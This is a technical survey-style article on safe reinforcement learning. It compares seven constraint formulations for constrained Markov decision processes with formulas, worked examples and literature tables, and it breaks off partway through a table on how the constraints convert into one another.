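# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: how the formulations relate, and how far theory reaches practical algorithms

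## Background on learning to act under a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Engineers apply it to robots, games, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second aim of keeping harm within bounds while the agent pursues reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies (rules for choosing actions) that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The distinction between learning and deployment matters because an agent that behaves safely once trained may have caused considerable damage during training.

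The example is a chemical reactor, adapted from *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). The controller earns reward for the product the reactor makes, and the harm to avoid is exceeding a fixed maximum temperature.

### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- a set of states $S$ (here, readings of temperature and pressure) and a set of actions $A$ (valve settings);
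- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step;
- a horizon $H$, the last step of an episode (one batch in the reactor);
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states.

"Markov" means that the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the reactor got there. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability for each action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value function then measures how good a policy is, as the average discounted reward it collects from a state $s$ onwards:

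$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h,a_h) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Averaging this over the starting states gives a single number for the policy, $V_r^{\pi}(\rho)$. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy that maximizes this number.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it gives early rewards more weight than late ones, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ with steps of a tenth of a second corresponds to an average lifetime of about two seconds. Discounting is mostly a convenience when applied to reward, but it is hard to justify for harm, because at $\gamma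 = 0.99$ an accident at step 100 counts only 0.37 times as much as the same accident at step 0. If the length of the episode is fixed and known, the designer can avoid this problem by setting $\gamma = 1$.

### Adding a cost

The constrained MDP adds a safety cost and a limit on it. The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, who considered a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to upper limits on the others. Safe reinforcement learning keeps this structure, with reward as the objective and a cost $c(s,a)$ that measures the harm at each step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the general problem as

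$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\pi) \le 0.$$

The function $f$ maps a policy to a number that is zero or negative exactly when the policy is acceptable, or feasible. For instance, if the average discounted cost must not exceed a threshold $\xi$, then $f(\pi) = V_c^{\pi}(\rho) - \xi$, where $V_c^{\pi}$ is the value function with cost in place of reward. Other choices of $f$ give the other formulations. When there are several costs, such as one for overheating and one for excess pressure, a policy must satisfy every limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the feasible set as the intersection of the feasible sets for each cost.

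Adding a constraint changes what the best policy looks like. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. This stops being true under a constraint, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows why with two states, left and right. On the left the agent may stay or move right; once on the right it stays there. Only the first step counts ($\gamma = 0$). Staying left earns 0 and being on the right earns 1. Moving from left to right earns 1 under the main reward but −1 under a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. (A cost is just such a second reward with the sign reversed.)

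Suppose three quarters of episodes start on the left. An agent that always moves scores −0.5 on the second reward, which is too low. An agent that never moves is feasible but earns only 0.25 on the first reward. An agent that moves with probability one in three scores exactly zero on the second reward and 0.5 on the first, so randomizing doubles the reward the agent can earn within the limit. If 60 percent of episodes start on the left, the best probability of moving is two in three, so the right policy depends on where episodes tend to begin. The agent still makes the harmful move in some episodes, and it stays within the limit because the harmless episodes offset them in the average.

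*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if some policy satisfies $M$ constraints, there is an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single cost limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. It also doesn't need to remember the past. In the infinite-horizon discounted problem, reward and cost depend only on how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state, and for any policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same discounted frequencies.

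Some engineers will want a deterministic policy, because it is hard to explain the decisions of a car or a website that acts at random. But checking whether a deterministic policy exists that meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. With randomisation and one constraint, the check takes polynomial time.

### Averages, probabilities and "almost surely"

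Chance enters an episode through the starting state, the policy and the transitions. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole episode:

$$p(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_H,a_H) = \rho(s_0)\,\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\prod_{h=1}^{H} P(s_h \mid s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\,\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

Three notions follow from this, and all are simple to define when the number of possible episodes is finite. The expected cost is the sum of each episode's cost times its probability. The probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of the episodes in which a violation occurs. A constraint holds almost surely when that probability is zero, so that no episode that can happen breaks the limit. The word "almost" matters only for continuous quantities. For example, a temperature drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of exactly equaling any given value, yet it must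 take some value, and "almost surely" allows exceptions of this kind.

A limit on expected cost can be much weaker than the same limit imposed almost surely. Let the cost be the minutes a batch spends above the maximum temperature, with a budget of one minute per batch. Controller A overheats for half a minute in every batch. Controller B overheats in only one batch in 100, but for 50 minutes. Both have an expected cost of half a minute, so both meet the budget in expectation, but only A meets it almost surely. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* calls the safety of the standard constrained MDP merely statistical, meaning that the limit applies to the average over many episodes and permits individual violations.

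But if any overheating at all ruins the product, B is the safer controller, because it ruins one batch in a hundred while A ruins every batch.

### What, how surely and when

The question "Is it safe?" combines at least three questions. One is what the limit applies to, which could be the total cost of an episode, the cost of each step, or whether the agent ever enters a forbidden state. Among the definitions that Gu and colleagues collect, one counts an agent as safe if it never reaches states that people have labelled unsafe. Another counts it as safe if it can always return to the states it has visited, so that its errors stay reversible.

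Formulations also differ in whether the limit must hold on average, with high probability, or almost surely. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an expected-cost version and a probability version from one general problem and notes that the two are not equivalent. Requiring more certainty usually lowers the achievable reward, because a stricter constraint leaves fewer policies to choose from, and Wachi and colleagues expect lower reward from the almost-sure formulations for this reason.

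The last question is when the constraint must hold. The condition $f(\pi) \le 0$ applies to one policy, normally the final one. Safety during training is a much stronger requirement, because every policy the agent tries must satisfy the condition, including the early ones it adopts when it knows almost nothing. Whether this matters depends on where training happens. An explosion in a simulated reactor harms no one. In a real reactor, an agent that explores at random has to reach a dangerous state before it can recognise it as dangerous, and García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk setting cannot avoid all such states without some outside knowledge.

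### How the agent learns

When the safety constraint matters depends on how the agent gets its data. In online learning, the agent interacts with the environment as it learns. In offline learning, it has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the offline safety problem in its usual form: from an earlier policy's records, find the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected total cost stays within the threshold. Offline training is harmless in itself, but once the new policy is deployed, it may take the system into conditions that the records hardly cover. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) counts this limited coverage among the basic difficulties of offline learning. It also treats a third setting, in which a simulator lets the agent sample any action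 in any state, so exploration is no longer an issue.

Online methods also differ in which policy collects the data. An on-policy method improves the same policy that it uses to act. An off-policy method acts with one policy (the behaviour policy) while it learns about another (the target policy), which allows bolder exploration and lets it reuse old experience (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). However, a safety guarantee about the target policy does not cover the behaviour policy, which is the one that can cause harm during training.

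A model-based method first estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, then plans as if the estimates were correct. A model-free method learns a value function or a policy directly, which takes less memory. With a model, the agent can predict the cost of an action before trying it, though the prediction is only as good as the model. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods use data as efficiently as possible in the simulator, online and offline settings, while standard versions of Q-learning, a classical model-free method, are less efficient in some regimes.

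The remaining distinction, between tabular and neural network policies, probably matters most for what researchers can prove. A tabular policy stores a separate entry for every state and action, so 1,000 states and 10 actions require 10,000 numbers. Such a table is infeasible for camera images. A neural network computes the action probabilities from the state using one shared set of parameters, so an update that corrects the behaviour in one state can change it in many others. Most theoretical work is on the tabular case. Chen and colleagues concentrate on tabular problems and say that sharp and complete results still exist only in relatively basic settings. For constrained MDPs, Gu and colleagues describe a substantial literature on the tabular and linear cases and a much younger one on deep networks.

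### Other ways to make safety part of the problem

A constraint is one of several ways to account for safety in reinforcement learning. García and Fernández divide the field into methods that change the objective and methods that change how the agent explores. They split the first group into four kinds of criterion: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained, and others largely from finance, such as value-at-risk.

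Under a worst-case criterion, the agent maximises the lowest return that can occur. In an example from Matthias Heger, one policy has an average return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst return of $44 + 2\gamma$, while a second has an average and worst return of $310 + 2\gamma$. A worst-case agent rejects the first policy, which maximises average return, and gives up one unit on average to avoid a possible loss of 266. Few people would object to that choice, but the criterion also gives full weight to disasters so rare that they may never happen. Gaskett tested a worst-case version of Q-learning on a simulated cliff edge and found that its pessimism could do more harm than good. A related version of the criterion guards against errors in the transition probabilities rather than bad luck.

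Risk-sensitive criteria subtract a penalty from the expected return, as in $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\omega$, where $R$ is the return, $\omega$ measures risk and a positive $\beta$ sets its weight. If $\omega$ is the variance of the return, it penalizes unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones. $\omega$ can also be the probability of ending in an error state. In both cases, the designer has to decide how much reward a unit of risk is worth. With a constraint, the designer instead specifies the acceptable amount of harm, which is often the number that a regulator or an engineer has.

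García and Fernández also criticize constraints. They object that the threshold can easily be too permissive or too restrictive, which makes it hard to choose, and that the methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The second objection seems fair against limits on averages over an episode, but it has less force against limits that hold at every step.

In the second branch, the objective is unchanged, but the agent explores more carefully, using demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk. These methods combine easily with a constraint. For example, the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, and so avoided many of the crashes that a random start would have caused.

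Two questions about the constrained approach remain surprisingly open. The first is how its formulations relate. Researchers choose $f$ in many ways, and a policy that is feasible under one formulation may not be feasible under another, so it is often unclear whether two results about "safe" agents concern the same problem. The second is how far the proofs apply to working algorithms. Many guarantees hold for tabular settings, known models or idealised optimisation, but the agents that people would like to deploy are neural networks trained on limited data.

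## The common safety constraints and why they were seldom compared

Wachi and colleagues picked out seven versions of the safety condition $f(\pi) \le 0$ that recur in the literature. All seven are paired with the same objective, the expected discounted reward, so they differ only in which policies they allow. The cost $c(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the total cost never falls during an episode and the agent can't make up for harm by behaving well later.

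### Constraints on averages

The expected cumulative constraint puts a budget $\xi$ on the average total cost of an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{h}\, c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le \xi$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost, which may differ from the one for reward. The constraint suits harm that adds up and is tolerable in small amounts. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes it as appropriate for resource consumption and wear and tear. The paper also gives the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. This seems a poor fit, because the battery can run out on a particular mission even if average consumption is below its capacity.

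Much of the appeal of this formulation is that cost has the same mathematical structure as reward. If both have the same discount factor, then for any weight $\lambda$

$$V^{\pi}_{r-\lambda c}(\rho) = V^{\pi}_{r}(\rho) - \lambda V^{\pi}_{c}(\rho),$$

so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise reward minus weighted cost without any change to its machinery. Well-known deep learning algorithms such as constrained policy optimization (CPO) build on this formulation.

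A designer who finds it hard to put a number on harm can instead list the unsafe states, $S_{\text{unsafe}}$, and limit the expected visits to them:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{h}\; \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}}) \le \xi$$

Each probability is also the expected number of visits at that step, since the agent is either in an unsafe state or not. Without discounting, the sum is therefore the expected number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states. A typical use is a robot at a disaster site, where the unsafe states might include the areas under a damaged roof. Every unsafe state counts the same, which is convenient but crude if some are much worse than others. Setting the cost to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere gives the same constraint.

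The expected per-step constraint limits the average cost separately at each time step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le \xi_h \quad \text{for every step } h$$

When a constraint limits the average cost at each step, a high cost at step 3 in some episodes can be offset by a low cost at step 3 in others, but not by a low cost at step 4. Few papers take this approach. An early example is OptLayer, a 2018 method for robots by Pham and colleagues. Limiting the average at each step makes most sense when random disturbances have no upper bound, because then no controller can guarantee a strict limit. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) limits the expected state of a linear system for this reason.

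### Constraints on probabilities

Sometimes the number of visits to unsafe states doesn't matter, because one is already a disaster. The joint chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any such visit:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\exists h:\; s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}}\right] \le \xi$$

The threshold $\xi$ is now a probability. "Joint" means the limit covers all steps of the episode together, which is much more demanding than the same limit at each step. If an agent runs an independent risk of 1 percent at each of 100 steps, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one violation. Spacecraft landing is a typical use. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea in that setting to 2006 work on planning under a cap on the chance of a crash. The constraint is hard to handle directly, so most authors approximate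 it or make strong assumptions about the system.

An almost-sure cumulative constraint keeps the budget on total cost but applies it to each episode instead of the average:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(C \le \xi) = 1$$

Here $C$ is the total discounted cost of one episode, whose average the expected cumulative constraint limits. This constraint on $C$ itself fits the robot's battery because it rules out missions on which the battery would run out. Sootla and colleagues proposed two algorithms for it in 2022, Sauté RL and Simmer RL.

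Other limits have nothing to do with totals. A robot's motors have a maximum torque, and exceeding it once can cause irreversible damage, however gentle the robot was before. The almost-sure per-step constraint with a fixed threshold expresses this:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } h$$

Researchers have used it for planetary exploration and medical treatment, often also requiring the agent to stay safe while learning. Control engineers have related tools, such as control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a safe region.

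The final formulation is the same except that the threshold can change over time:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi_h\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } h$$

In 2023, Wachi and colleagues introduced the "generalized safe exploration" problem, in which the per-step safety threshold can vary, as the speed limit does for a car on a road where the limit changes. A varying threshold can also represent how much of a budget is left, which connects per-step limits with limits on totals.

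| Formulation | Condition | Plain reading | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_h \gamma_c^h c(s_h,a_h)] \le \xi$ | The average episode stays within the budget | Wear and tear |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\sum_h \gamma_c^h\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}}) \le \xi$ | The agent rarely enters listed states, on average | Robot at a disaster site |
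| Joint chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\exists h: s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}}] \le \xi$ | Few episodes contain any violation | Spacecraft landing |
| Expected per-step cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_h,a_h)] \le \xi_h$ for all $h$ | The average cost is low at each step | Control under unbounded noise |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\sum_h \gamma_c^h c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi] = 1$ | Every episode stays within the budget | Battery capacity |
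| Almost-sure per-step cost, fixed threshold | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi] = 1$ for all $h$ | No step exceeds the limit | Motor torque |
| Almost-sure per-step cost, time-varying threshold | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi_h] = 1$ for all $h$ | No step exceeds the limit for that step | Changing speed limits |

The survey leaves several other formulations out of its analysis. In finance, the designer may want to cap the variance of the return. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel required that the agent always be able to return to its safe starting state. Some rules are easier to write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "always avoid region X unless Y happens". Software can convert such a rule into a small automaton that tracks whether the agent has obeyed it, and the designer can include the automaton's state in the agent's state. In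 2021, Yang and colleagues stated the constraints in ordinary language.

The survey also omits a constraint closer to the seven. It includes a budget that must hold on average and one that must hold with probability one, but not one that must hold with, say, 95 percent probability. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) does list this form, which caps the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. Its example is a family phone plan whose members may exceed their share of the data only a limited number of times. Kushwaha and colleagues also discuss limits on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. These limits are useful when the size of a rare disaster matters as well as its probability.

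### One robot under all seven constraints

Suppose a robot makes two trips. On each trip it can take a shortcut, with reward 1 and cost 1, or the long road, with reward 0 and cost 0. The budget is 1 and there is no discounting. For constraints that need a list of unsafe states, the shortcut is the only unsafe state.

The robot has four fixed plans, one for each combination of roads on its two trips. A random policy instead tosses a fair coin before each trip and takes the shortcut on heads. It takes two shortcuts with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and none with probability 1/4, so its expected cost is 1, which equals the budget. The policy exceeds the budget with probability 1/4 and takes at least one shortcut with probability 3/4.

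The budget of 1 applies directly only to the three constraints on totals, so the designer has to choose a new threshold for each of the others. The table uses a probability of 1/2 for the joint chance constraint, half the budget per trip for the expected per-step and fixed-threshold constraints, and a limit of 1 on the first trip and 0 on the second for the time-varying constraint.

| Constraint | Shortcut twice | Shortcut, then long road | Long road, then shortcut | Long road twice | Coin before each trip |
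|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected visits to the shortcut at most 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of any shortcut at most 1/2 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Expected cost at most 1/2 on each trip | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Total cost at most 1, almost surely | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cost at most 1/2 on each trip, almost surely | no | no | no | yes | no |
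| Cost at most 1, then 0, almost surely | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The expected and almost-sure budgets differ only in whether they allow the coin. In this example, the robot's maximum reward is 1 under either budget, and it can reach that by planning exactly one shortcut.

The expected per-step constraint admits the coin policy, which exceeds the overall budget in a quarter of cases, but rejects both single-shortcut plans, which never exceed it. It rejects them because they put all their cost on one trip, while the coin policy spreads the same average cost over two. If the designer sets the limits to 1 and 0 instead, the constraint admits one of the single-shortcut plans and rejects the coin policy. So the policies it admits depend heavily on how the designer divides the budget between steps.

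The joint chance constraint is sensitive to a different choice, the value of its limit. If the limit rises from 1/2 to 0.8, the coin policy becomes feasible but a plan with one certain shortcut remains infeasible, even though both have the same expected cost. At a limit of 1, the constraint rules out nothing.

Now suppose the robot tosses one coin, remembers the result, and takes the same road on both trips. Its expected cost is still 1/2 on each trip and 1 in total, so the three constraints on averages give the same result for this policy as for the one with two tosses. But with one toss, the robot exceeds the budget with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, and takes at least one shortcut with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4. A joint chance constraint with a limit of 1/2 therefore allows the one-toss policy and rejects the two-toss policy, even though the one-toss policy exceeds the budget more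 often. This is the right choice if taking any shortcut is the harm, but the wrong one if the harm is exceeding the budget.

The almost-sure per-step constraint with a fixed threshold can't express "one shortcut in total", because a threshold below 1 forbids every shortcut and a threshold of 1 permits two. Time-varying thresholds can permit a shortcut on only the first trip or only the second. But no pair of thresholds chosen in advance lets the robot take its one shortcut on either trip and still rules out taking two. The second threshold would have to depend on what the robot did on the first trip.

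### Which formulations the algorithms use

Wachi and colleagues found little work comparing these constraints, even though they can differ a lot. They suggest this is because research in the previous decade concentrated on new algorithms, and earlier surveys classified the field by method rather than by formulation.

The survey's own 46-row table of representative work allows a rough check of the first explanation. The last column below counts the algorithms that also appear in one of the shared software libraries the survey tracks, such as OmniSafe and SafePO.

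| Formulation | Rows | Share | Years of the listed work | In a shared library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | 22 | 48% | 2017–2023 | 13 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 4 | 9% | 2020–2023 | 0 |
| Joint chance constraint | 4 | 9% | 2015–2022 | 0 |
| Expected per-step cost | 4 | 9% | 2018–2023 | 0 |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | 2 | 4% | 2022 | 2 |
| Almost-sure per-step cost, fixed threshold | 8 | 17% | 2016–2023 | 0 |
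| Almost-sure per-step cost, time-varying threshold | 2 | 4% | 2023 | 0 |

(One work appears under two formulations, so there are 45 different works.)

Almost half of the rows use expected cumulative cost. These works were chosen to illustrate each formulation, so the share across the field is probably higher. Wagner and colleagues say that most existing work has an expected-cost limit, and Gu and colleagues found the same for methods based on constrained MDPs. Because so many algorithms solve the same problem, researchers could run a full set of comparisons for a new one without considering another constraint.

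The software probably reinforced this. All 15 algorithms in the shared libraries constrain cumulative cost, and 13 of them limit its expected value. A newcomer who downloads a library therefore gets a formulation along with the algorithms, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. Benchmarks have a similar effect. Safety Gymnasium, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, has a customary cost threshold of 25, and researchers compare algorithms by how much reward they earn at that threshold. Wagner and colleagues object that no positive amount of catastrophic harm is acceptable, so in such cases the threshold is a tuning parameter of the algorithm rather than a safety requirement.

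Another possible reason, which the survey doesn't emphasise, is that some of the formulations are recent. All the work listed in the table on the almost-sure cumulative constraint and on time-varying thresholds dates from 2022 or later, so nobody could have compared all seven formulations much before the survey appeared in 2024.

### How earlier surveys were organised

The second explanation is only partly right. Wachi and colleagues describe five surveys from 2020 to 2023 as focusing on methods, but at least three of these also cover the type of constraint.

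Liu, Halev and Liu sort by constraint before they sort by method. They separate cumulative constraints, which limit a sum or mean, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step. They divide the cumulative kind into limits on expected values and limits on probabilities, and the instantaneous kind into constraints the agent can check with a formula, such as a computer's storage capacity, and those it has to learn about from data, such as network delays. But they compare only the methods, scoring them on performance, scalability, computational complexity and theoretical support, and do not show how to convert one type of constraint into another.

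*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers only constraints that must hold at every step, so it can show little about how they relate to other types. It argues that many critical real-world constraints are of this kind (a robot, for example, may release a glass only over a stable surface), whereas most work on constrained MDPs had dealt with cumulative or chance constraints. The survey divides methods by whether they are safe during training or only after it, and by whether a single policy chooses the action or a separate safety monitor corrects it.

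Gu and colleagues organise their review around five questions, on safe policies, the amount of data they require, applications, benchmarks and open challenges. They sort the methods into model-based and model-free, and describe three of the other surveys on the list, including the one by Liu, Halev and Liu. The survey by Brunke and colleagues, on robotics, defines soft, probabilistic and hard constraints but is mainly about using control theory to make learning safe. The survey by Kim and colleagues is about techniques, including some outside reinforcement learning. Several authors had therefore noticed that safety constraints come in different types, but they mostly did not explain when a policy that satisfies one type also satisfies another.

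### Different fields, different words

The formulations also have separate origins. Constrained MDPs come from operations research, where the model is typically known. Control theorists developed much of the work on joint chance constraints, and also the barrier functions and Lyapunov functions (which certify that a system remains stable) used in many per-step methods. Researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of software and machines, contributed temporal logic and shields. Many of the papers that require safety at every step of training take the idea of safe exploration from Sui and colleagues, who studied it in 2015 for bandit problems, in which each choice has an immediate result and does not affect later states.

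Each field made its own assumptions, so comparing their constraints takes more than translating notation. For example, Pfrommer and colleagues handle a joint chance constraint by assuming that the system is linear and its dynamics are known. A typical deep learning paper with an expected-cost constraint assumes neither. If the first method is safer, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the constraint and how much from the extra knowledge of the system.

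Inconsistent vocabulary also makes the constraints harder to compare. Papers call a limit that applies at every step "instantaneous", "state-wise" or "hard". Conversely, they use "chance constraint" for different conditions. Wachi and colleagues apply it to the probability of visiting an unsafe state, whereas *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) applies it to the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. For the robot that tosses a coin before each trip, the first probability is 3/4 and the second is 1/4.

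### Comparisons in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to compare formulations more often, though usually only two at a time and mainly to justify departing from expected cumulative cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* observes that a policy with a small expected cost can still have a non-negligible probability of an unsafe episode. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes a similar objection and adds that the usual constraint also averages over starting states. It therefore uses a limit that must hold at every step. Wagner and colleagues want an agent that never incurs any cost. They replace this requirement with a constraint on expected cumulative cost with a threshold of zero, which works because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are almost surely all zero.

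Other papers state more explicitly what their guarantee means. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability. The paper explains that "safe" means an expected total cost below the limit, and that the probability refers to the randomness of learning. The guarantee is easy to mistake for a chance constraint, but individual episodes can still exceed the limit when it holds.

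A few papers go further and work out how the feasible sets relate. According to *MDPO* (2026), the policies that satisfy a cumulative constraint and those that satisfy a per-step constraint generally overlap only in part. However, if the per-step limit is at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the cumulative budget, every policy that satisfies the per-step constraint also satisfies the cumulative one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of 25, a per-step limit of 0.25 or less makes the budget redundant. The general problem in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* also includes percentile limits and conditional chance constraints.

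These are examples and not a systematic count, so it is hard to say how large the change is, but expected cumulative cost is still the default. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the 2024 survey with connecting the formulations, and they give several pages of applications for other types of constraint, from drone altitudes to bankruptcy. But for most of their own survey they assume an expected cumulative constraint, because it covers many practical cases and has well-developed theory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers problems where the agent has to infer a safety constraint that nobody has written down. The agent learns both the cost function and the threshold, but the paper assumes from the start that the constraint is a limit on expected cumulative cost.

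## When one constraint can be rewritten as another

All seven formulations maximize the same reward, so two of them pose the same problem whenever they allow the same policies. Wachi and colleagues compare the formulations by their sets of feasible policies. They conclude that limits on averages can be rewritten as the expected per-step constraint, and that limits that must hold with probability one can be rewritten as the almost-sure per-step constraint with a time-varying threshold. These two formulations would then cover most of the other five. The algebra is correct, but whether the conclusion follows depends on which variables a threshold may be a function of.

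### Three relations between formulations

A formulation leaves blanks for the designer to fill, such as the cost function and the threshold. Each way of filling them gives a particular constraint $f$, with the feasible policies

$$\widehat{\Pi}(f) = \{\pi : f(\pi) \le 0\}.$$

Formulation 1 is transformable into formulation 2 if every constraint $f_1$ of formulation 1 has a counterpart $f_2$ in formulation 2 with $\widehat{\Pi}(f_1) = \widehat{\Pi}(f_2)$. A formulation is "identical or more general" than a group of formulations if each of them is transformable into it. Formulation 2 is a conservative approximation of formulation 1 if every $f_1$ has a counterpart $f_2$ with $\widehat{\Pi}(f_2) \subset \widehat{\Pi}(f_1)$, so any policy that satisfies $f_2$ also satisfies $f_1$. In all three definitions, the states, actions, transitions and rewards stay the same.

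For example, a limit on expected visits to unsafe states can be rewritten as a limit on expected cumulative cost, using the 0-or-1 cost described earlier. A limit on cumulative cost cannot always be rewritten as a limit on visits to unsafe states. If a gentle action and a harsh one are available in the same state and lead to the same next state, a cost function can assign a higher cost to the harsh one, but a list of unsafe states cannot distinguish them because both actions involve the same states.

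Conservative approximation is a weak requirement on its own. For example, an almost-sure per-step constraint with all thresholds at zero allows only policies that never incur cost, and those policies satisfy every budget. The definition still holds if no such policy exists and the feasible set is empty. The reward lost under the stricter constraint therefore matters too, and the definition doesn't measure it.

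### The remaining budget

The main tool for turning a limit on a total into limits on single steps is the remaining budget. Write $c_h$ for the cost at step $h$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor on cost. Before step $h$, the agent has used up the discounted costs of steps 0 to $h-1$. Subtracting these from the budget $\xi$ and dividing by $\gamma^h$ expresses what is left in the units of step $h$:

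$$\eta_h = \gamma^{-h}\left(\xi - \sum_{h'=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{h'}c_{h'}\right)$$

At the start nothing has been spent, so $\eta_0 = \xi$. Multiplying $\eta_{h+1}$ by $\gamma^{h+1}$ gives the same bracket with one more cost subtracted, which is $\gamma^h\eta_h - \gamma^h c_h$. Hence

$$\eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma}, \qquad \eta_0 = \xi.$$

The agent can update the remaining budget from its previous value and the latest cost, without storing the rest of the episode.

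It follows from the recursion that $c_h \le \eta_h$ exactly when $\eta_{h+1} \ge 0$, which means that the discounted costs up to and including step $h$ are within the budget. Now suppose the whole episode stays within the budget. Costs are never negative, so every earlier subtotal is also within it, and $c_h \le \eta_h$ at every step. Conversely, if $c_h \le \eta_h$ at every step, then it holds at the last step $H$, which says that the whole episode is within the budget. Therefore

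$$\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma^{h}c_h \le \xi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_h \le \eta_h \ \text{ for every } h = 0,\dots,H.$$

Wachi and colleagues print this lemma with the sum on the left ending at step $h-1$, which can't be right. If a robot has a budget of 1 and takes two shortcuts, each with a safety cost of 1, its total cost before the second shortcut is only 1, but the second shortcut puts it over the budget. The paper's proof uses the sum up to $H$, as above.

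Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the budget is 2, and the first three steps have costs of 1, 0.5 and 0. The remaining budget falls from 2 to 1.11 and then to 0.68, and rises to 0.75 after the step without cost. A cost of 0.7 at the next step would stay within the budget, but a cost of 0.8 would bring the discounted total to 2.03. The remaining budget rises during a harmless step because discounting makes later costs count for less. Four harmless steps in a row would raise it from 0.68 to 1.03, enough to allow one step at the maximum cost of 1. If harm is equally bad whenever it happens, this is another reason to set $\gamma = 1$.

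The argument also holds only if costs can't be negative. If a robot can recharge, it might use 2 units of energy on one step and regain 1 on the next, for a total cost of 1. That meets a budget of 1 at the end of the episode but fails the check at the first step. With negative costs, passing every per-step check still keeps the total within budget, but it is no longer necessary.

### The two "most general" problems

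Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to connect limits on totals with limits on steps. They rely on four substitutions.

| Original constraint | Rewritten as | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to unsafe states | Expected cumulative cost | Cost 1 in unsafe states, 0 elsewhere |
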